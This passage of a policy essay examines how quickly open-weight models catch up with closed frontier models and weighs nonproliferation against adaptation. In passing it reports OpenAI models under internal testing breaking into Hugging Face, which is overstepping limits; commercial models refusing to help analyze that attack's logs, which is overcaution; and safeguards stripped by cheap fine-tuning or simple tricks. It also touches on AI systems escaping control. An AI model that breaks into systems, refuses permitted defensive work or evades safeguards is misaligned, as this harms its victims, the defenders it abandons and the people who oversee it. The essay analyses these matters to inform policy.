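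The framework may not cover open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Protect Democracy describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code. If so, the government reviews only models that it could still withdraw later. The reason may be partly legal, since publishing a file looks more like speech than running a paid service does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

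American approval rules cannot bind foreign developers. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host a model from Moonshot or Alibaba, and forbid federal agencies to use it, but people could still download it from a server abroad. If open-weight models trail the closed leaders by about four months, a one-month review uses up a quarter of an American company's lead over them. Delay may slow some foreign developers too, since they can't train on the outputs of a model that is not yet on sale.

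Defenders have roughly the same four months to repair their systems before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Reviewers can help by giving hospitals and banks early access to the new model during that time. If reviewers withhold it from everyone, hospitals and banks will be just as vulnerable when the open version arrives.

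## How AI capabilities spread and how fast

The four-month lag between closed and open-weight models is an average, and other measurements range from five weeks to ten months. They differ because researchers test different abilities and disagree about when one model has caught up with another. The lag also depends on how an ability spreads. People can use a downloaded model the same day, but turning a published idea into a model can take months of work and a great deal of computing power.

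### What each channel transfers

Publishing a model's weights transfers the most capability, because anyone who downloads them gets all of the model's abilities at once. The developer also loses the chance to improve the safeguards as people find ways around them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

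The recipient still needs hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill almost three times the combined memory of the two Apple desktops that can run Muse Spark Open. Most people therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. Home computers never run the original frontier model, but they gain its abilities through newer, smaller models. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 result that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

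Publishing a method spreads the idea, but those who adopt it still have to pay for the data and computing power to use it. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a design that processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. This kept thousands of processors busy at once, a gain equivalent to having perhaps seven times as much computing power. Every leading language model now builds on it. Developers can also learn from a rival's product even if no paper explains how it works. When OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, other laboratories worked out the main advances and reproduced them. Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle that repeats with each big advance.

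The leading companies now guard their methods more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Distillation transfers behavior from a stronger model to a weaker one. A developer can train the weaker model on the stronger model's answers and can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. The weaker model improves mainly at the kinds of task the developer asked about, and it must be fairly capable to begin with. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from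 American models.

Public evidence shows that distillation took place, but it is hard to tell how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress it explains. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, thinks that it accounts for some of the progress but cannot say what share. On one popular index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, although they have less computing power. Large-scale distillation could produce that pattern, but it is also easier to follow than to lead, and the Chinese laboratories may have concentrated on the skills that the index measures. The committees received classified briefings and may know more.

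Employees who change jobs take knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former Meta and Google researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and by December it had released Mixtral 8x7B, which Cloutier and colleagues credit with starting open models' progress toward GPT-4's level. Governments would have trouble stopping knowledge from spreading this way. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

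Theft can transfer either methods or weights. Someone who steals weights gets a finished model without paying to train it, but not the next version or the people who know how to build it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A government that stole a model would probably keep quiet about it, so none of the published measurements of how long capabilities take to spread would include it.

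### Measuring the lag

Most tests of AI models are useful for only a year or two, because early models all fail them and later ones all pass. To compare models across longer periods, Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts a model's score on a test as

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. The S-shaped function *σ* keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues estimated these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. But a single number hides specialization, as when Claude models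 did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images.

Using this index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average since January 2023. The lag varied a lot. It disappeared for a time in mid-2024, when Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched the best closed model, and returned when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

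In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the closed leader had not been significantly better. This favors the open models, because one that scores slightly lower still counts as having caught up if the difference could be due to chance. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. A rough check gives about seven months, since the open models were 8 points behind on the index and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

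The increase from three months to four does not show that the gap is growing, because the earlier estimate had a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI calculated it somewhat differently.

Another method sets thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, instead of using an index. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, passed several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released on January 20, 2025, passed several of the same ones, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, the best open models in 2026 were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

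The most likely reason for the difference is that developers train their models on public test questions, or on tasks much like them. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, so its own estimate of the lag may be too low. The private tests, however, may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in one of the private tests, which could have raised its models' scores.

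Cloutier and colleagues also compared models by their combined score on tests typical of each model's period. By this measure, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, instead of 4.3. DeepSeek R1 was 12 points short in January 2025 and did not close the gap until an updated version in May. R1 had matched o1-preview on some thresholds long before it did so overall.

For models that carry out long tasks on their own, Cloutier and colleagues found shorter lags. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that open models catch up twice as fast with each generation. Three generations are weak evidence for this, especially as the researchers chose the models and tests by judgment. They also say they prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though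 Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

### Kimi K3

How far Kimi K3 appears to lag behind leading models depends heavily on the choice of test. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. Using Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Epoch AI's method, applied to early results, gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

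More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, and Kimi K3 is very good at these. Moonshot's own list of tests included none on hacking or biology and little difficult mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. It is reasonable to say that Kimi K3 had nearly caught up in programming, but not in mathematics.

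All these figures are measured backward, from today's best open model to the closed model it matches. A government deciding how to handle a new closed model needs to know how long the model's abilities will stay exclusive, which may be longer than these figures. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and expected them to reach the general level of Mythos Preview, the April 2026 version of Mythos, in March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months. This forecast assumes that the trend continues, but a single new method could change it.

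The lag between what the leading laboratories have and what anyone can download is also several months longer than the lag between two public releases, because laboratories can finish models months before releasing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Anthropic may have had Mythos for 114 days before it released Fable. Companies can use an unreleased model in their own research during that time.

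### Hacking abilities and GLM-5.3

The lag matters most for safety in hacking, because it determines how much of a head start defenders get. AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

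Open models were also cheaper to use. One full attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude, which may partly make up for the DeepSeek model being weaker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, rated GLM-5.2 less highly. It judged the model to be probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

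Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had at first shared Mythos Preview only with selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with similar abilities. In simulated tests, simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against protected Claude models.

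Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if customers distrust a free competitor. But CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rated it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry combined many tests into one score, while Fasano and colleagues focused on whether the model could build working attacks. An open model can therefore match Mythos Preview in that important skill and still be further behind overall.

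In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, five months after the US Commerce Department had Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the level of Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that open-weight models lag the frontier by about as much as before, while the abilities available to everyone have grown.

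Attackers do not need the newest model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
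| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Score thresholds, 2026 | 9 public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Score thresholds, 2026 | 8 private tests | 8 to 10 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's method | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Long tasks done independently | 4.8 and 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
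| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### The falling cost of a given ability

An ability can also spread because developers keep finding better designs, training methods and data, so they need fewer operations to create it from scratch. Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁶/6ᵗ operations *t* years later, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year. A hundredfold fall would take log 100/log 6 years, or about 2.6.

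The table also gives the price of the computing, based on the cost per operation for the Swiss model Apertus. This price excludes staff and failed experiments and assumes that chips do not get cheaper.

| Time since the first model | Operations for the same ability | Cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | $267 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $45 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $7.4 million |
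| 2.6 years | 10²⁴ | $2.7 million |

A large company or a government could afford the first sum, and many universities could afford the last. The timing depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and sixfold a year is higher than earlier estimates. At threefold a year, the hundredfold fall would take 4.2 years.

Some open models have caught up faster than general gains in training efficiency alone would explain. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's closed Grok 4 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 have almost the same capability score. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months later, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about one eighty-sixth as many operations. General efficiency gains of sixfold a year would have reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of only 2.7 over that time. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok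 speculative. Even so, a difference this large suggests that Moonshot also benefited from distillation or its own skilled engineering.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute the training used. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

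Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because laboratories find better algorithms by running many experiments. A company with more chips can try more ideas, even if each finished model takes fewer operations than outsiders expect.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

More efficient training helps the richest developers as well as their followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the computing power it already has.

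An ability can become common while the gap between laboratories stays the same. Suppose that a leading laboratory can use 10²⁶ operations and a smaller one 10²⁵, and that efficiency improves sixfold each year. After one year, the smaller laboratory can do what previously took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the leader can do what previously took 6 × 10²⁶. The smaller laboratory reaches the leader's original level in about 15 months, but by then the leader has also advanced and can still use ten times as many operations.

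Pilz, Heim and Brown infer that the biggest investors in computing power will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, which gives them and governments some time to prepare. Their argument is strongest if everyone learns of a better method at about the same time. If the leader keeps the method secret, only the leader benefits at first, and the gap widens. Distillation narrows the gap by giving followers some of the benefit of a method they do not know.

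Whether the gap between models or their absolute level of capability matters more depends on the purpose. In a contest between two countries' armed forces or research programs, a six-month lead may be decisive. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs an open model good enough to get past the hospital's defenses.

### Chinese models in American companies

Many businesses have also found an open model good enough. The two House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models and published their joint report on November 20, 2026. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory.

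Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely American companies use these models. A company can also download a model, alter it, rename it and sell it as part of a product to customers who may never learn where the model came from.

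The committees found that companies adopt Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and close enough to the frontier, and because, in the committees' view, American developers do not yet offer an open alternative as good for the price. Meta had released Muse Spark Open only five weeks before the report came out, so it had not had time to win over many of these customers. Because the committees chose companies that already used Chinese models, their findings do not show how common such use is across the economy.

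The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, compare the use of Chinese AI models by American companies to the earlier use of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Small American telephone companies bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace than radio equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

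The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a telephone company depends on its supplier for parts and repairs. Airbnb's copy of Qwen would keep working if Alibaba cut off all contact, though Airbnb would not get the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee says some newer Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so, American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already have, but those models would fall steadily further behind the frontier.

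## The argument that AI is too widespread to control

If American companies can run Chinese models for free, so can criminals and hostile states. Many people conclude from this that a government gains little by restricting the next model.

1. Rivals match new capabilities within months. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) say this, particularly of rival states, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.
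2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, infers that no country acting alone is likely to contain them.
3. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see this as a main difference from nuclear weapons.
4. A state that restrains itself only helps its rivals. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, American restrictions have moved the frontier instead of curbing attacks, and Chinese laboratories now lead in open-weight releases.
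5. Enforcement would require intolerable surveillance. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), makes this case in the most detail.
6. Governments should therefore pursue adaptation instead of control.

Few of these authors accept the whole argument. Toner is open to some controls on frontier development, Kapoor and Narayanan see some use in short delays, and Gomes wants international oversight of AI hardware.

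### Fast imitation and missing bottlenecks

The claim about fast imitation is broadly right. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and a more cautious estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models on the test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

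Nobody can recall published weights. Gomes adds that keeping a model closed does not make its safeguards secure. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's paid service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can at least cut off a customer who does this.

The comparison with uranium is less convincing because, although copying a finished model takes no scarce material, training a new one takes scarce chips. This is why Gomes, who thinks governments cannot contain the software, wants them to govern the hardware.

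### What a few months can buy

Toner calls the time that a lag gives society to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that a dangerous capability will spread, and it ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast.

A government can lengthen the buffer between the forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It can test models early so that the forecast comes sooner, and keep new models closed to delay the capability's spread. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

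The value of a buffer is easiest to see in software security. In April 2026, Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with selected defenders, such as Apple and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. The program produced far more warnings than programmers could handle. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* gives the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
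|---|---|
| Found by the scans | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as genuine and serious | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The maintainers had repaired about one in seven of the flaws they knew about, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. At their pace of roughly 50 repairs a month, they would have finished about 250 by September, when the comparable GLM-5.3 became available to everyone. Anthropic had disclosed more than twice that many flaws by May. The five months were useful because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw. But more programmers to write and test repairs would probably have helped more than another month of secrecy.

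A repair also does nothing until someone installs it, and administrators have reason to be careful, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare a buffer without preparation to China's zero-Covid policy, which controlled the virus for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because China's vaccines were weaker and many elderly people had not taken them.

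Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the defenders whose failure would do the most harm, turn frontier models into tools that a hospital or water utility can operate, and send engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already investing more than $40 million in automatic repair tools for hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon admit that buffers make people wait longer for useful products, prevent outsiders from checking what developers say about a restricted model, and cause organizations without access to fall behind those that have it.

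### Fixed capabilities and the moving frontier

How long a restriction can work depends on what it is meant to prevent. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Because a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, a permanent ban on it would have to cover a few laboratories at first, then hundreds of companies, and eventually anyone with a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

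| Harm | What it depends on | What holding back a new model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known pathogen | A fixed level of expert help | Delay, while others prepare |
| Criminals break into a hospital's computers | A model good enough to beat the hospital's defenses | Delay, while the hospital repairs its systems |
| One state gains a military advantage | A lead over the other state's models | A longer lead, if nobody steals the weights |
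| Developers lose control of a new system | How capable the newest system is | Prevention, for as long as nobody builds the system |

Some people reply that defenders with the newest model will always beat attackers with an older one, so only staying ahead matters. Toner thinks this is true in some cases. The argument applies well to a web browser that updates itself within days, but poorly to a water plant that runs software from a company that no longer exists.

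The warning about surveillance therefore applies to permanent bans on a fixed capability, but not to a short restriction on a new model. To enforce a short restriction, a government can inspect the few laboratories able to train such a model and does not need to monitor home computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a government would stop there. To keep a capability scarce, it would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 did all three. A law with published standards and court review would avoid at least the last. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restrictions to say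 in advance where the restrictions would end, a fair demand that few proposals meet.

### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but do not expect to keep it from China.

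Hendrycks and colleagues argue that giving everyone the same AI model does not cancel out the danger, because attackers often have the advantage. A new pathogen can spread while scientists are still working on a treatment. Power and water systems may run for years with known flaws because their operators can't shut them down for repairs. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with expert help from AI.

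They propose to track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect weights and research from theft, and build safeguards into the models companies offer to the public. Virologists and others with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would also agree to prohibit releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. If all this worked, terrorists would be limited to models below the dangerous level, while most people could still use AI freely.

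The plan is less intrusive than its critics sometimes suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues think securing laboratories against a superpower's spies is implausible, since trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers. They would also rather make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse than require them to apply for licenses.

Their case is strongest for biological weapons, because a single success could kill a great many people and defenses take years to develop. But they give no end date for the restrictions, even though the cost of the capability keeps falling. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that open models were already close to the proposed limit in the year the plan appeared. A high test score, however, does not mean that a novice could make a weapon. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

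The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and to stop China from stealing American models, which is much like using an adaptation buffer.

### Restraint between rivals

According to the racing argument, a state that slows its developers will lose to one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this applies to a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and neither state could verify that the other had stopped.

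The argument is much weaker against withholding weights. A company that withholds a model's weights can still use the model while keeping it from rivals. If it published the weights, a rival state could use them the same day. A government that fears losing a race therefore has a reason to oppose open releases of its companies' best models, though those companies may lose customers abroad to Chinese developers.

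Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organization had banned. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many chips or tools they would have used without those restrictions.

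Rivals can also have a common interest in restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation. An engineered pandemic would threaten China as much as the United States, so neither government gains when terrorists obtain a dangerous model. Both would have to act, though, because an open-weight release from either country can undo the other's restrictions.

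Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They predict that if a project seems likely to give its owner lasting dominance, rival states will sabotage it by corrupting its training, hacking its power supply or, in the extreme, bombing its data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If every state expects such an attack, none gains by racing ahead, and each can hold back without relying on the others' promises. But states would have to find one another's projects and judge correctly which were dangerous, and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections and clear warnings to reduce that risk.

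The argument for racing also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Rushing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system, in which case both sides lose.

### Whom withholding delays

People who argue for withholding an AI model usually assume that attackers are the ones delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when this is true. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organized criminals, can steal a model, distill it or use a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, often lack the means to find a substitute.

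Suppose that a developer withholds a model. Group *i* finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of λᵢ per year, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λᵢt). Compared with withholding, immediate release therefore raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by

qᵢ · e^(−λᵢt),

where qᵢ is how useful the model is to the group. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), then after one year release has added 0.39 to the attackers' capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Withholding the model would have held back defenders more. But opportunistic attackers, who have almost no substitutes, gain nearly the full 1 from release. The comparison also reverses if defenders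 find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability.

To compare release policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here *W* is total welfare, *b* is the benefit from using the model, *H* is the harm from attacks, and ρ is the discount rate for later effects. *I* is a one-time loss, which for open releases reflects the fact that the weights can't be recalled. Harm grows with attackers' capability and opportunistic misuse, and shrinks as more defenders use the model. Commey calculated the welfare of four policies under one baseline set of values, then found the best policy for each of 2,048 other combinations of values.

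| Policy | Welfare at baseline (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Immediate release with safeguards tends to be the best policy when sophisticated attackers would soon have a substitute anyway and many defenders can use their access for protection. The safeguards deter casual misuse, although experts can remove them. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest quarter.

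Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access won almost as often as immediate release with safeguards when the ranges were wider (32.3 against 33.4 percent), but only 7.7 percent of the time when they were narrower. The model therefore can't show whether a particular system should be released, but it does show what a government would need to measure first.

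It also gives the chance that a selected defender finishes its work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In this formula, μ is the defenders' speed, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. At the baseline, defenders need just under five months on average (μ = 2.5), and a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. If attackers needed four months on average to find a substitute (λ = 3), even an unlimited head start would succeed only 45 percent of the time. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise that to over 60 percent.

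An incident in July 2026 showed how restrictions can hinder defenders. OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. ORF Middle East points out that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the American models most capable of hacking, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next.

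Commey suggests that providers could give verified victims emergency access as an alternative to publishing weights. Open weights may also be of little use to a small defender, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against the attempts that still occur, and remedying the damage when defense fails. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into revealing passwords. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognize such emails, and keep false documents among its secrets to mislead a thief. The table gives more of the paper's examples.

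| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attacks on power grids or hospitals | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share warnings | Backup power; practiced repair plans; compensation |
| Fake media in an election | Make election interference a crime | Teach voters to spot fakes; verify authentic recordings | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
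| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human review and audits | Remove harmful systems from their roles |

Society has to keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work, which can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Software security gives grounds for optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free tools have long found some kinds of software flaw far faster than any person could. Those tools mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best and could use the tools first. The early internet was less reassuring, since teenagers could bring down major websites before defenses improved. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments neglect the work of improving defenses because it takes legislation, money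 and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

Adaptation can fail if the technology moves too fast. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the benefit of adaptation depends on whether defenses improve and spread faster than open models and attackers' access to them. Some harms, such as deaths from a pandemic, also cannot be reversed the way a hospital can restore its computers from a backup.

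Loss of control is even harder to adapt to, because people may no longer have the power to remove a harmful AI system from its role. Bernardi and colleagues mainly consider a gradual loss, which leaves time for audits and new laws. A system that suddenly escaped human control might leave no time for either. Toner is much less confident that societies can adapt to loss of control than to misuse by people, with which they have long experience. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise recommends preparation to reinforce the governance of advanced AI, not to replace it.

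### Past models and the next one

The argument for abandoning control is strongest for models whose weights are already public. It does not show that a government must allow the next frontier model, which nobody has copied yet. Toner explicitly excludes frontier models from the case against nonproliferation.

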